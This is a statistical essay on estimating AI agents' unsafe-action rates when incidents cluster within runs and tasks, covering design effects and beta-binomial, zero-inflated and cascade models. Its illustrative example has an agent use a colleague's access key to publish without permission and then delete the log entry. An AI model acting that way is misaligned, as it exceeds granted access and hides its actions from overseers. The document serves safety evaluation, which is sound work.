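# Estimating how often AI agents act unsafely when incidents cluster within runs

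## Counting unsafe actions, affected runs and affected tasks

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, to do a job in many steps with little supervision. Some of those steps can do harm, such as deleting files the agent had no permission to touch or sending a password to an outside server. To estimate how often this happens, developers and auditors run the agent many times, count the unsafe steps and calculate a rate. The uncertainty of that rate is hard to estimate because unsafe steps often cluster. One attempt at a job may contain dozens, and the next several hundred attempts may contain none. Standard formulas assume that observations are independent, so on clustered data they give margins of error that are too small, sometimes by a factor of five or more.

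### Actions, runs, tasks and incidents

Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a coding agent that must fix a login system that accepts empty passwords. That job, with its instructions and starting files, is a *task*. A *run* is one complete attempt at the task, from the first instruction until the agent stops. (Anthropic calls this a trial; other authors call it an episode, trajectory or rollout.) During the run, the agent opens source files, edits one, runs the tests and edits again. Each such tool call or command is an *action*.

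Suppose the agent has no permission to publish its repair. It finds a colleague's access key in a configuration file, publishes with that key, and then deletes the log entry. Publishing with the key and deleting the entry are two unsafe actions, but a security team would probably file one report. An *incident* can mean a single unsafe action or a linked group that reviewers count as one, so an incident count is of little use without the grouping rule. An *affected run* contains at least one unsafe action, and an *affected task* has at least one affected run.

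Actions are grouped within runs, runs within tasks, and tasks within larger groups, such as those drawn from the same code repository. Model version is another grouping, since evaluators usually test several versions on the same tasks. At every level, outcomes within a group tend to be similar.

Evaluators also have to decide which actions count. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) classes a run as unsafe if at least one action the agent executed breaks a safety criterion. It does not count actions that the agent only proposed or that a safeguard blocked. This rule suits measuring harm done, but estimating what the agent would do without the safeguard requires counting blocked attempts too. The study also excludes runs that its judges could not resolve, unless they had already found a violation. This gives a higher rate than treating those runs as safe would.

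### The same 50 unsafe actions, spread out or concentrated

Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 runs of 100 actions each, and reviewers find that 50 of the 100,000 actions are unsafe, a rate of 0.05% per action. In a *spread* result, 50 runs contain one unsafe action each, so 5% of runs are affected. In a *concentrated* result, two runs contain 25 unsafe actions each, so 0.2% of runs are affected.

Two events are independent when learning about one does not change the odds of the other. If all *n* = 100,000 actions were independent and each had the same probability *p* of being unsafe, the number of unsafe actions would follow the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in repeated coin tosses. Its mean is *np*, here 50, and its variance is *np*(1−*p*), which is almost the same because *p* is small. For rare events, the binomial is close to the Poisson distribution, which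 needs only the expected count. *Modeling Count Outcomes from HIV Risk Reduction Interventions*, which compares models for counts of risky behaviour, explains that the Poisson assumes independent events and a constant rate, so its variance equals its mean. Repeated acts by one person are not independent, and the variance then exceeds the mean.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. The usual method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for tests of language models with independent questions. For a count of 50, it gives 50 ± 14, or 36 to 64. An exact Poisson calculation, which works better for small counts, gives about 37 to 66.

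This interval is reasonable for the spread result, because 50 runs went wrong separately, but it is wrong for the concentrated result. There, each unsafe action shares its run with 99 other actions, of which 24 are also unsafe. That is about one in four, compared with one in 2,000 overall. Only two independent events occurred, the two runs that went wrong. The exact binomial interval for 2 affected runs in 1,000 is about 0.02% to 0.72%, so its upper limit is about thirty times its lower limit.

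*Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* (Parsons, Teare and Sitch, 2018) distinguishes the unit of observation from the experimental unit, which is the smallest thing an experimenter can independently assign to a treatment. If a technician repeats a haemoglobin test several times on each blood sample, the repeats show how consistent the test is, but not how much samples differ between patients. An evaluator who reports 100,000 actions as the sample size makes the same mistake as a technician who counts every repeat as a separate blood sample.

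The difference grows more visible when a developer projects the result onto a million runs of the same kind:

| Projection to a million runs | Spread result | Concentrated result |
|---|---|---|
| Affected runs | 50,000 (37,000 to 65,000) | 2,000 (240 to 7,200) |
| Unsafe actions | 50,000 (37,000 to 66,000) | 50,000 (6,000 to 180,000) |

Even the range of 6,000 to 180,000 is too optimistic, because it assumes that every affected run contains 25 unsafe actions, and only two runs support that assumption. A third, rarer kind of run, in which all 100 actions are unsafe, could easily have been absent from the first thousand runs.

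### Measuring how much the data cluster

Overdispersion is variance beyond what the binomial or Poisson model predicts. In both results the mean number of unsafe actions per run is 0.05. The variance is just under 0.05 in the spread result, about what the Poisson model predicts, and about 1.25 in the concentrated one, 25 times the mean. *A demonstration of modeling count data with an application to physical activity* explains that ignoring overdispersion makes standard errors and intervals too small, in some cases severely. The simplest correction in that paper is to estimate the ratio of observed to predicted variance and multiply the model's variance by it. Multiplying the variance by 25 makes the interval five times as wide, because width is proportional to the square root of the variance.

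The intraclass correlation, or ICC, also measures this clustering. It is the correlation between two outcomes from the same group, or equivalently the share of the total variance that lies between groups. It is 0 when outcomes in the same group are no more alike than outcomes from different groups, and 1 when they are identical. For actions within runs, the ICC is about 0 in the spread result and 0.24 in the concentrated one, close to the one-in-four chance above.

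From the ICC follows the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. With *m* observations in each group,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC.

The concentrated result has *m* = 100 and an ICC of 0.242, so the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.242, or about 25. Dividing the 100,000 actions by 25 gives an effective sample size of 4,000, which means the clustered actions carry about as much information on the rate as 4,000 independent ones. Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when runs are long. With 100 actions per run, an ICC of 0.01 gives a design effect of 1.99, which cuts the effective sample size by about half.

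The correction can give impossible results when unsafe actions are rare. Multiplying the usual margin by five turns 50 ± 14 into 50 ± 69, a range that includes negative counts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula as a first-order heuristic. Kaur recommends a model that represents the dependence directly, such as the beta-binomial, in which the risk varies from group to group. That seems right with only two affected runs, because the design effect can reveal a clustering problem but is a poor basis for an upper limit.

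### Clustering one level up

The runs may not be independent either. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 100 tasks with ten runs each, and the 50 affected runs in the spread result are all ten runs of five tasks. Runs of the same task then always agree, so the ICC between them is 1, the design effect is 10, and the effective sample size is 100, the number of tasks. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same limit for patients within medical practices, where measuring a second patient would add nothing if all the patients in a practice were identical. The share of affected runs is still 5%, but its 95% interval widens from about 3.7–6.5% to about 1.6–11.3%.

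Real agent data fall between the extremes. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two OpenAI models 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. They found ICCs from 0.304 to 0.774 across models and difficulty levels. At those values, ten runs on each of 100 questions would give about as much information as 125 to 270 independent runs. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) is an industrial maintenance benchmark with questions in families of about 45, each family built from one rule. Its ICC is about 0.9 and its design effect about 40, so the effective sample is roughly 130 questions. Accounting for this clustering raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Miller found standard errors up to three times the naive ones on a reading test with many questions per passage.

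Groups of tasks can matter too, though the size of the effect varies widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect against observed results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. The ICC between tasks from the same repository was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories carried about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. On a mathematics test with ten variants of each of ten templates, nominal 95% intervals contained the right score only 51% of the time. The plain formula also underestimated the growth in standard deviation on that test by 13 to 21%, until Qiu accounted for the small, finite pool of templates. These measurements all concern right and wrong answers. The ICC of a rare unsafe action could be quite different, so an evaluator should not use one from a capability test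 without checking that it applies.

The interval should include variation between tasks if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the tasks tested. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of 2026 guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from performance across the wider population of similar questions. If only the 100 tasks matter, having five bad ones among them adds no uncertainty, and the interval needs to cover only the randomness between runs of the same task. Safety claims nearly always extend beyond the test set, so the wider interval, which includes variation between tasks, is usually more appropriate.

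### Choosing the rate for the question

If unsafe actions all do about the same damage, expected harm can be estimated from the rate per action or the mean number of unsafe actions per run. The spread and concentrated results are equally bad on this measure. The share of affected runs estimates the chance that a given run includes an unsafe action, which is 5% for the spread result and 0.2% for the concentrated one.

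A company about to deploy an agent may care most about the chance of at least one incident. If a run goes wrong with probability *p*, and *n* runs are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026), a test of an agent with access to tools, calculates a chance of more than 92% for 50 tasks with a 5% risk each. The spread result has the same 5% risk per run, so its chance over 50 runs is also about 92%. In the concentrated result, the chance is 9.5%. Using the rate per action and treating the 5,000 actions as independent would give 92% for both, overstating the concentrated risk almost tenfold. Ignoring clustering therefore makes the interval for the rate too narrow but the chance of at least one incident too high, so the error is not always towards reassurance. The same error can occur when runs cluster within tasks. If five tasks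 in 100 always go wrong, the rest never do, and a customer runs one randomly chosen task 50 times, the chance of at least one incident is 5%, but treating the runs as independent would give 92%.

Published metrics include both per-run and per-step rates. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) averages policy violations over runs but also divides total human interventions by total steps, which gives long runs more weight. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends per-step rates for debugging and for rules that must hold at every step, and per-run rates for release decisions in high-risk fields, where harm usually arises from a whole run. It advises evaluators to report both, because an agent can look safe on average and still produce rare, catastrophic chains of actions.

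When a developer publishes only one of the per-task and per-run rates, readers often cannot recover the other. Kaur examines the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 test prompts. Here, each prompt corresponds to a task and each response to a run. The exact 95% interval for the per-prompt rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the per-response rate, which is the relevant one for users, who receive responses.

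### Two sources of clustering

One run can contain 25 unsafe actions for two reasons. Runs may differ in risk because some tasks give the agent more reason to act unsafely or more ways to do so. Anthropic notes that an agent may succeed on 90% of attempts at one task and 50% at another. Or one unsafe action may lead to another, as when an agent uses a stolen key and then hides the fact. Counts per run can't be used to distinguish these explanations, and both can produce an ICC of 0.24. Beta-binomial and zero-inflated models describe runs that differ in risk, while cascade models describe unsafe actions that make further ones more likely.

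The order of actions helps somewhat to distinguish a steady risk from a cascade. With a steady risk of 25% per action, the first unsafe action would come on average at the fourth action, and the rest would be scattered through the run. A cascade looks more like a long clean stretch followed by a dense block of unsafe actions. This pattern is not conclusive, because an obstacle at action 60, such as a refused permission, could raise the risk of every later action without any unsafe action causing another. The distinction matters when deciding whether to restart the agent from a clean state. A restart has a good chance of producing a clean run after a cascade, but if the task itself is dangerous, it exposes the agent to the same danger again.

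## Statistical models for runs that differ in risk

Most models for clustered counts have two stages. First, each task or run has its own level of risk. Unsafe actions then occur at random at that level. The models differ in how the risk varies between tasks or runs and in whether some runs have no risk at all.

### Affected runs per task: the beta-binomial model

Suppose an evaluator runs each task *m* times and counts the affected runs for each task. If every task had the same probability *p* of an affected run, these counts would follow a binomial distribution. The beta-binomial model instead gives each task its own *p*, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The mean risk is μ = α/(α + β). For a given mean, risk varies more between tasks when α + β is smaller.

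Averaging the binomial probability over all values of *p* gives the chance of *y* affected runs:

P(*y*) = C(*m*, *y*) × B(α + *y*, β + *m* − *y*) / B(α, β),

where C(*m*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* runs out of *m*, and B is the beta function, a standard integral. It follows that

- mean = *m*μ
- variance = *m*μ(1 − μ) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ], with ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)
- P(0) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *m* − 1)/(α + β + *m* − 1)

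Here ρ is the ICC. Two runs of one task share only *p*, so their covariance is the variance of *p*, which is μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1). Dividing this by the variance of a single outcome, μ(1 − μ), gives ρ. The term in square brackets is the design effect from the previous section. Each factor in P(0) is the chance that the next run is clean given that all earlier runs of the task were clean.

A mean risk of 5% and an ICC of 0.5 give α = 0.05 and β = 0.95. About 79% of tasks then have a risk below 1%, and about 4% have a risk above 50%. With ten runs per task, the model predicts that 86% of tasks will have no affected run, compared with 60% if every task had a 5% risk. After nine clean runs on a task, the tenth has a 99.5% chance of being clean, because nine clean runs suggest that the task is safe.

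### The litter effect in toxicology

Toxicologists face the same problem when they expose a pregnant animal to a chemical and then examine her pups. Pups from the same litter tend to respond alike, which toxicologists call the litter effect. *Improving basic and translational science by accounting for litter-to-litter variation* compares rodent littermates to fraternal twins, who share many genes and a womb.

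In 1975, D. A. Williams applied the beta-binomial to such data from 32 pregnant rats, half on a normal diet and half on a diet treated with a chemical. Lindsey and Altham reprint and reanalyse the counts in *Varieties of over- and underdispersion models for binary data*. In the control group, 142 of the 158 pups alive at four days survived to 21 days (90%), against 114 of 147 in the treated group (78%). But survival varied widely among the treated litters. Four lost no pups, and one lost all seven. A binomial model with a separate survival rate for each diet fitted badly, with a deviance (a measure of misfit) of 87 when it should have been near 30.

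Their beta-binomial estimates imply an ICC of about 0.02 in the control group and 0.32 in the treated group. Allowing for this correlation raises the standard error of the difference between diets from 0.33 to 0.46 on the log-odds scale. Lindsey and Altham suggest that the chemical may have had little effect on most litters and a severe effect on a few. A new version of an agent could likewise be as safe as before on most tasks and much less safe on a few. A comparison of two versions should therefore let both the mean and the ICC differ.

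A model can fit clustered data well without identifying what causes the clustering. The software company SAS gives an example in which researchers checked whether the bones of 585 fetuses from 81 pregnant mice had hardened normally. It compares the beta-binomial with a model in which some fetuses in a litter all respond identically and the rest respond independently. The two models have the same mean and variance but assume different causes of clustering. On AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better), they scored 316.6 and 315.1, while the binomial, which assumes independence, scored 409.8. These scores are clear evidence against independence but give little basis for choosing between the two explanations.

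All of this analysis requires counts for each litter. Fox, Hogan and Davis (2016), in *Dose-Response Modeling with Summary Data from Developmental Toxicity Studies*, point out that scientific articles usually give only totals for each dose group, which aren't enough to estimate the variance correctly. An agent evaluation that publishes only the overall share of affected runs has the same problem, which a table of affected runs per task would fix.

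### Unsafe actions per run: the negative binomial model

The negative binomial distribution allows for differences in risk between runs when modeling counts of unsafe actions, as the beta-binomial does for affected runs. It extends the Poisson distribution by letting the rate vary between runs. The expected count in a run is μ*V*, where μ is the average over all runs and *V* is a multiplier for that run. The multiplier follows a gamma distribution, one of a family of distributions over positive numbers, with mean 1 and variance 1/*k*. A small value of the shape parameter *k* means that runs differ greatly.

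For a run with a given multiplier, the count has mean and variance μ*V*. The overall variance is the average of these variances, μ, plus the variance of the means, μ²/*k*. The chance of a clean run is the average of e^(−μ*V*) over the gamma distribution. So

- mean = μ
- variance = μ + μ²/*k*
- P(0) = (1 + μ/*k*)^(−*k*)

Suppose μ is 0.05, as in the spread and concentrated results of the previous section, and *k* is 0.01. The variance is 0.05 + 0.0025/0.01 = 0.30, six times the mean. The chance of a clean run is 6^(−0.01), or 98.2%, so about 1.8% of runs are affected, compared with 4.9% under the Poisson model. Since the mean over all runs is 0.05, an affected run contains 0.05/0.0178, or about 2.8, unsafe actions on average. Nearly half of affected runs contain just one, and about 4% contain ten or more.

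Runs also differ in length. For patients followed for different periods, Konietschke, Friede and Pauly (2018), in *Semi‐parametric analysis of overdispersed count and metric data with varying follow‐up times*, give the negative binomial variance as *t*λ + *t*²λ²/*k* (in the notation used here), where *t* is the length of follow-up and λ the rate per unit of time. The same formula suits agent runs if one multiplier applies to the whole run. If each stretch of a run had its own independent multiplier, the variance would grow in proportion to *t*. Haslett, Parnell and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Excess Zeros in Count Data*, point out that the two models are identical when all observations have the same expected count. Tests on runs of equal length therefore cannot distinguish them. In the example above, if runs were ten times as long, 3.9% would be affected with one multiplier per run,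 compared with 16% with a new multiplier for each stretch.

### Models with a risk-free share

Neither model so far includes a run with exactly zero risk. Lambert (1992), in *Zero-Inflated Poisson Regression, With an Application to Defects in Manufacturing*, proposed one that does, for soldering faults on circuit boards at AT&T Bell Laboratories. When the equipment is properly aligned, faults may be nearly impossible, and when it is misaligned they occur at random. In the zero-inflated Poisson model, or ZIP, a run is risk-free with probability ω. Otherwise its count is Poisson with mean λ. A clean run can arise in either way, so

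- P(0) = ω + (1 − ω)e^(−λ)
- P(*y*) = (1 − ω)e^(−λ)λ^*y*/*y*! for *y* of 1 or more
- mean = μ = (1 − ω)λ
- variance = μ + μ²ω/(1 − ω)

Lambert's experiment had 675 board areas, each with 48 soldered leads. 81% of the areas had no faults, and 5.2% had nine or more. Even the most complex Poisson model predicted only 71% and 3.7%. The zero-inflated Poisson (ZIP) model fitted much better, and it could distinguish conditions that had the same average number of faults for different reasons. One combination of coating and solder was more often in the fault-free state, while another had fewer faults when outside that state. Two agents with the same average number of incidents could differ in the same way.

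Lambert also tried a negative binomial model, which predicted the zeros and the large counts almost as badly as the Poisson model. The poor fit is weaker evidence for a fault-free state than it appears, because the model used a single multiplier for all 27 areas of a board and so could not represent differences between them. An evaluator would get a similarly poor fit from a model that lets risk vary between tasks when it really varies between runs of the same task. An earlier experiment at another factory gave better evidence for a fault-free state. It had produced few zeros, a plain Poisson model had fitted it well, and the ZIP estimates for the faulty state agreed with its results.

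The hurdle model makes a different split. One part gives the probability π that a run is affected, and the other describes how many unsafe actions an affected run contains, usually with a Poisson distribution that excludes zero:

- P(0) = 1 − π
- P(*y*) = π × e^(−λ)λ^*y*/[*y*!(1 − e^(−λ))] for *y* of 1 or more
- mean = μ = πλ/(1 − e^(−λ))
- variance = μ(1 + λ − μ)

If the two parts share no parameters, an evaluator can fit them separately, using all runs for the first and only runs with at least one incident for the second. This is convenient when, for example, a permission setting affects whether an agent acts unsafely in a run but not how many incidents occur if it does.

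The models differ in how they explain a clean run. In the negative binomial, every run carried some risk, however small, and a clean run had a low rate or was lucky. The beta-binomial explains a clean task the same way. In the ZIP model, a clean run was either risk-free or risky but lucky, and the probability that it was risk-free is ω/P(0). The hurdle model does not separate these two cases and treats a clean run only as one that did not cross the hurdle. When all runs have the same parameters, the ZIP and this hurdle model can describe the same zero-inflated counts equally well, so the choice between them depends on how one interprets a clean run.

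These models can give different answers when tasks differ, and using a single zero-inflation parameter for all tasks can then distort the estimates. Haslett and colleagues reanalyse an experiment that counted the roots on 270 apple shoots grown under 8 or 16 hours of light a day. Of the 64 shoots without roots, 62 had received 16 hours. A hurdle model with one constant probability predicted 24% zeros in every group and also distorted the estimated group means. For agents, the same mistake would be to assume that the share of risk-free runs is equal for tasks with and without access to production systems.

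### Why many zeros do not prove that some runs are risk-free

A set of runs can be 98% clean whether or not most of them were risk-free. The negative binomial example above has 98% clean runs and no risk-free group. A ZIP model can match that example's mean and share of clean runs, with 98.1% of runs risk-free and an expected 2.6 unsafe actions in each of the rest. The table compares the models, all with a mean of 0.05 unsafe actions per run.

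| Model | Affected runs | Runs with ten or more unsafe actions | Affected runs if runs were ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 4.9% | practically none | 39% |
| Negative binomial, one multiplier per run | 1.8% | 1 in 1,400 | 3.9% |
| Negative binomial, fresh multiplier for each stretch | 1.8% | 1 in 1,400 | 16% |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 1.8% | 1 in 140,000 | 1.9% |

The last three rows have the same number of zeros but differ in every quantity a developer would want to forecast. The ZIP forecast for long runs also assumes that a risk-free run stays risk-free however long it lasts, which is doubtful for an agent that keeps opening new files.

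Runs with very low risk are hard to distinguish from runs with no risk. With a shape of 0.01, the negative binomial gives about 86% of runs an expected count below one in a million. Rose, Geist and Bruschettini (2025), in *Count data, rates, rate differences, and rate ratios in meta‐analysis*, define zero inflation as an excess of zeros from a subpopulation whose risk is low but not necessarily zero. In practice, the simpler model is often enough. Haslett and colleagues describe a 2005 comparison by David Warton of 1,672 measures of species abundance, in which the negative binomial had a better average AIC than both the ZIP and the zero-inflated negative binomial. Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company, advises analysts to consider an ordinary negative binomial before adding a zero-inflation term.

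Many analysts settle the matter with the Vuong test, which compares how well two models predict the observed data. R Documentation's *Vuong's non-nested hypothesis test*, a help page for the statistical language R, gives ZIP against ordinary Poisson as an example of its use. Wilson (2015), in *The misuse of the Vuong test for non-nested models*, shows that this is an error. The version of the test in common use assumes that its statistic follows a normal distribution when the two models fit equally well, which requires, among other things, that no parameter lies at the edge of its permitted range. The ZIP model becomes the Poisson when ω is 0, and ω cannot be negative, so this comparison puts ω at the edge of its range. Wilson simulated 100,000 samples from a Poisson distribution, and the statistic was far from normal, with practically no values below zero. Desmarais and Harden (2013), in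 *Testing for zero inflation in count models*, proposed a correction, but Wilson objects that such adjustments shift the statistic's distribution without changing its shape.

Comparing a zero-inflated Poisson (ZIP) model with a Poisson is the wrong way to test for a risk-free group when the data are overdispersed. Campbell (2019), in *The consequences of checking for zero-inflation and overdispersion*, simulated negative binomial data with no risk-free group and found that the Vuong test often favored the ZIP model, because the Poisson was wrong for the data. The test rarely favored zero inflation when it compared a negative binomial model with its zero-inflated version.

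A likelihood-ratio test between the negative binomial and its zero-inflated version is more defensible, provided that the analyst allows for the fact that the simpler model sets the zero-inflation probability to zero, the edge of its range. One way is to simulate many data sets from the fitted negative binomial, fit both models to each, and count how often the zero-inflated model improves the fit by at least as much as it did on the real data.

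AIC picks the right model somewhat more often than a sequence of tests, but neither is reliable in small samples. Across Campbell's simulations, AIC picked the true model for 77% of data sets and the tests for 58%. In one setting with 100 observations and a 10% risk-free share, AIC picked the ZIP model 31% of the time and the tests 2%. The Poisson means in these simulations were at least 1.6, about thirty times the 0.05 in this example, so picking the right model would usually be even harder for agent data with rare unsafe actions. Choosing a model and then testing a hypothesis on the same data can also produce false positives. With 2,000 negative binomial observations, AIC wrongly chose the zero-inflated version 13% of the time. In those cases, the next test found a non-existent effect 24% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Evaluators who plan to compare agents should name their model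 before they see the results.

### Data that could separate the models

Haslett and colleagues conclude that telling these models apart takes rich and varied data, including observations with very large expected counts, and checks on both the zeros and the largest counts. For agents, the data should include some long runs and some tasks with strong temptations. Long runs help distinguish the models because the three in the table that agreed on 1.8% give predictions ranging from 1.9% to 16% at ten times the length.

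Repeating clean tasks also helps, but slowly. If each run of a risky task has a 5% chance of being affected, ten clean runs multiply the odds that a task is risk-free by only 1/0.95^10, or about 1.7. A hundred clean runs multiply them by about 170. But if the chance is 0.1%, a hundred clean runs multiply the odds by only 1.1, and no realistic number of repetitions will distinguish these tasks from risk-free ones.

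A more direct approach is to record whether each run offered any opportunity for the unsafe act. Lambert notes that the mathematics becomes much simpler if the analyst can observe which items were in the perfect state, because the likelihood then splits into two parts that can be maximised separately. Suppose the unsafe act is using somebody else's access key, and 18 of 1,000 runs are affected. If a usable key was within reach in only 40 runs, the agent misused it in 45% of them, but if one was within reach in 900 runs, the agent misused it in 2%. Both cases could produce the same counts of unsafe actions, but the first agent would be far more dangerous in a company that leaves keys in many files.

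An agent can create its own opportunities to act unsafely. If it searches the whole disk for keys, a record of "key seen" partly measures the agent's conduct. It is better to define opportunity by the environment at the start of the run, such as whether the disk contained a key the agent could read. Even then, a run with no listed opportunity may have offered one that nobody thought of.

### Fitting and checking with few events

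The amount of information depends mostly on how many runs and tasks are affected, not on the total number of runs. Lambert advises using only simple models for the Poisson mean when few counts are positive. In Lambert's simulations, about half the observations were positive, yet with 25 observations the average estimate of one coefficient for the risk-free share was off by a factor of about 4,500. Intervals from the normal approximation were unreliable even with 100 observations. Intervals based on the likelihood ratio did much better, after Lambert excluded samples with too little information to estimate the model.

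Estimates of *k* are also unreliable. Konietschke and colleagues note that maximum-likelihood estimates of overdispersion are biased even when the model is right, and that whether it is right can hardly be checked in small samples. Different methods can also give very different estimates. In the concentrated result of the previous section, two runs in 1,000 contained 25 unsafe actions each, for a mean of 0.05 and a variance of about 1.25. Choosing *k* to match the variance gives about 0.002. Under that model, nearly seven runs would be affected on average, and two or fewer would be affected only about 4% of the time. Choosing *k* to match the 998 clean runs gives about 0.0004, but the model's variance is then about 6, nearly five times the observed one. No value of *k* matches both the variance and the number of clean runs. A ZIP model fits better here, but only because the two affected runs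 have equal counts. A third affected run with a single unsafe action would be strong evidence against it.

An evaluator can check a fitted model by using it to simulate many data sets of the same design and comparing them with the real one on the number of clean runs, the largest incident count in any run, the number of affected tasks and the largest number of affected runs in one task. A model may match the number of clean runs but fail to match the largest count, and the run with that count may account for most of the harm. Refitting the model without the worst task shows how much the conclusion depends on that task.

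A hierarchical Bayesian model can represent variation between tasks and between runs at the same time. It gives each task its own risk and assumes that these risks follow a common distribution. The mean and spread of that distribution have a prior, which expresses beliefs held before seeing the data. Estimates for tasks with little data then also draw on data from the other tasks. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, a task with no affected runs in ten gets an estimated risk of 0.05/11, or 0.45%, instead of zero. Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Lu (2006), in *Bayesian analysis of zero-inflated regression models*, developed this kind of analysis for factory defects.

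The choice of distribution for risk across runs also matters. *A comparison of observation-level random effect and Beta-Binomial models for modelling overdispersion* reports simulations in which a model with normally distributed random effects gave biased estimates on beta-binomial data, while a beta-binomial model worked on both beta-binomial data and data generated with normal random effects. Both models estimated the variation between populations poorly when overdispersion was high.

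With few events, the prior can decide the answer, because the evidence for clustering can depend on which task a single affected run belongs to. Suppose 100 tasks with ten runs each produce two affected runs, and the mean risk is fixed at 0.2%. If the two runs belong to different tasks, the data are about 24 times as probable under a beta-binomial model with an ICC of 0 as with an ICC of 0.5. If they belong to the same task, the data are about 23 times as probable with an ICC of 0.5 as with an ICC of 0.

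Smaller correlations are harder to rule out. With the two runs in different tasks, the data are only 2.2 times as probable under an ICC of 0 as under an ICC of 0.1, and an ICC of 0.1 would still nearly double the variance. An analyst considering only these two values would lower the probability of 0.1 from 50% to 31%, or from 80% to 65%, depending on where they started.

A prior that looks harmless can also give strong clustering very little probability. For example, a prior for *k* concentrated around 1 largely excludes the value of 0.01 in the example above. With a mean of 0.05, a shape of 1 gives a variance of 0.0525 and 4.8% affected runs, almost the same as the Poisson. A safer way to choose a prior is to simulate evaluations from it and check that they include both spread and concentrated results. Earlier evaluations of similar agents on similar tasks can narrow the prior further. If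 two reasonable priors still give materially different answers, the evaluator needs more tasks, since more runs of the same tasks add little information about how tasks differ.

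## Models in which one unsafe action makes the next more likely

In the beta-binomial, negative binomial and zero-inflated models, each run or task has a fixed level of risk. In cascade models, the risk depends on what has already happened in the run. The simplest ones use one probability that the next action is unsafe if the run has had no unsafe actions so far, and another if it has had at least one.

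### The hazard of a first unsafe action

The hazard at action *t* is the probability that action *t* is unsafe, given that all earlier actions in the run were safe. A run stays clean for *n* actions only if it gets past each one in turn, so

P(no unsafe action in *n*) = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ).

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give this product as the general form in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. It holds even when actions depend on each other, because each hazard is the probability of an unsafe action given that none came before it. If the hazard is *h* at every action, the chance that a run contains at least one unsafe action is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

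Even a small hazard per action can affect many runs if the runs are long. At 0.05% per action, the rate in the spread result, 0.5% of ten-action runs are affected, 4.9% of 100-action runs and 39% of 1,000-action runs. A rate per run therefore means little without the run length. Suppose 2% of one agent's runs are affected in a test with 20 actions per run, and 8% of another agent's runs are affected in a test with 100. The second agent has the lower hazard, about 0.08% per action compared with 0.10%.

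The number of actions may also be the wrong measure of a run's length. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) defines the hazard per safety-critical opportunity instead of per turn of dialogue. If an agent can do harm only by deleting files, a thousand extra file reads add no risk.

When the hazards are unknown but the average rate per action is known, adding up that rate over all the actions in a run gives an upper limit on the share of affected runs. *TRACE* (2026) uses this limit, called the union bound, for unsafe responses in long conversations. The bound holds under any dependence between actions but can be far too high. It gives 100 × 0.05% = 5% for both the spread and the concentrated result, although in the concentrated result only 0.2% of runs were affected.

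The average hazard can fall as runs get longer without any run becoming safer. Suppose 2% of runs have a constant hazard of 5% per action and the other 98% have a hazard of zero. At the first action, the average hazard is 0.1%. After 50 actions, most of the dangerous runs have had an unsafe action, and the average hazard among runs that haven't is 0.008%. An evaluator who extrapolated the initial 0.1% to 100 actions would expect 9.5% of runs to include an unsafe action, when the true share is 2%.

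A similar question arises for agents' ordinary failures. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard of failure per minute of work, measured in the time a human would take. Ord has since concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of success against task length cannot establish this decline, because tasks with different constant hazards can produce the same curve as a declining hazard.

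Repeated runs of the same tasks provide a better test. If every task has a constant hazard, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a task twice as long succeeds, even if the hazard differs between tasks. If the hazard rises during a task, the two short runs are more likely to both succeed than the long run is to succeed. Zhao's comparison assumes that runs of the same task are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one continued. Zhao found signs of a rising hazard for five leading models in one release of data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. An evaluator could test for the same pattern in unsafe actions by comparing pairs of 100-action runs with single 200-action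 runs.

### The simplest cascade

Now suppose that after each unsafe action, the next action is also unsafe with probability *b*, and otherwise the cluster ends. A cluster then contains exactly *k* actions with probability (1 − *b*)*b*^(*k*−1), which is the geometric distribution. It follows that

- mean cluster size = 1/(1 − *b*)
- variance of unsafe actions per run = mean × (1 + *b*)/(1 − *b*)

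The second formula assumes that clusters start independently at a low, constant rate, so their number is Poisson. The mean count is the expected number of clusters times the mean cluster size. The variance is the expected number of clusters times the mean squared size, which is (1 + *b*)/(1 − *b*)². Dividing the variance by the mean gives the ratio. At *b* = 0.5, clusters average two actions and the variance is three times the Poisson value. At *b* = 0.9, they average ten actions and the variance is 19 times the Poisson value.

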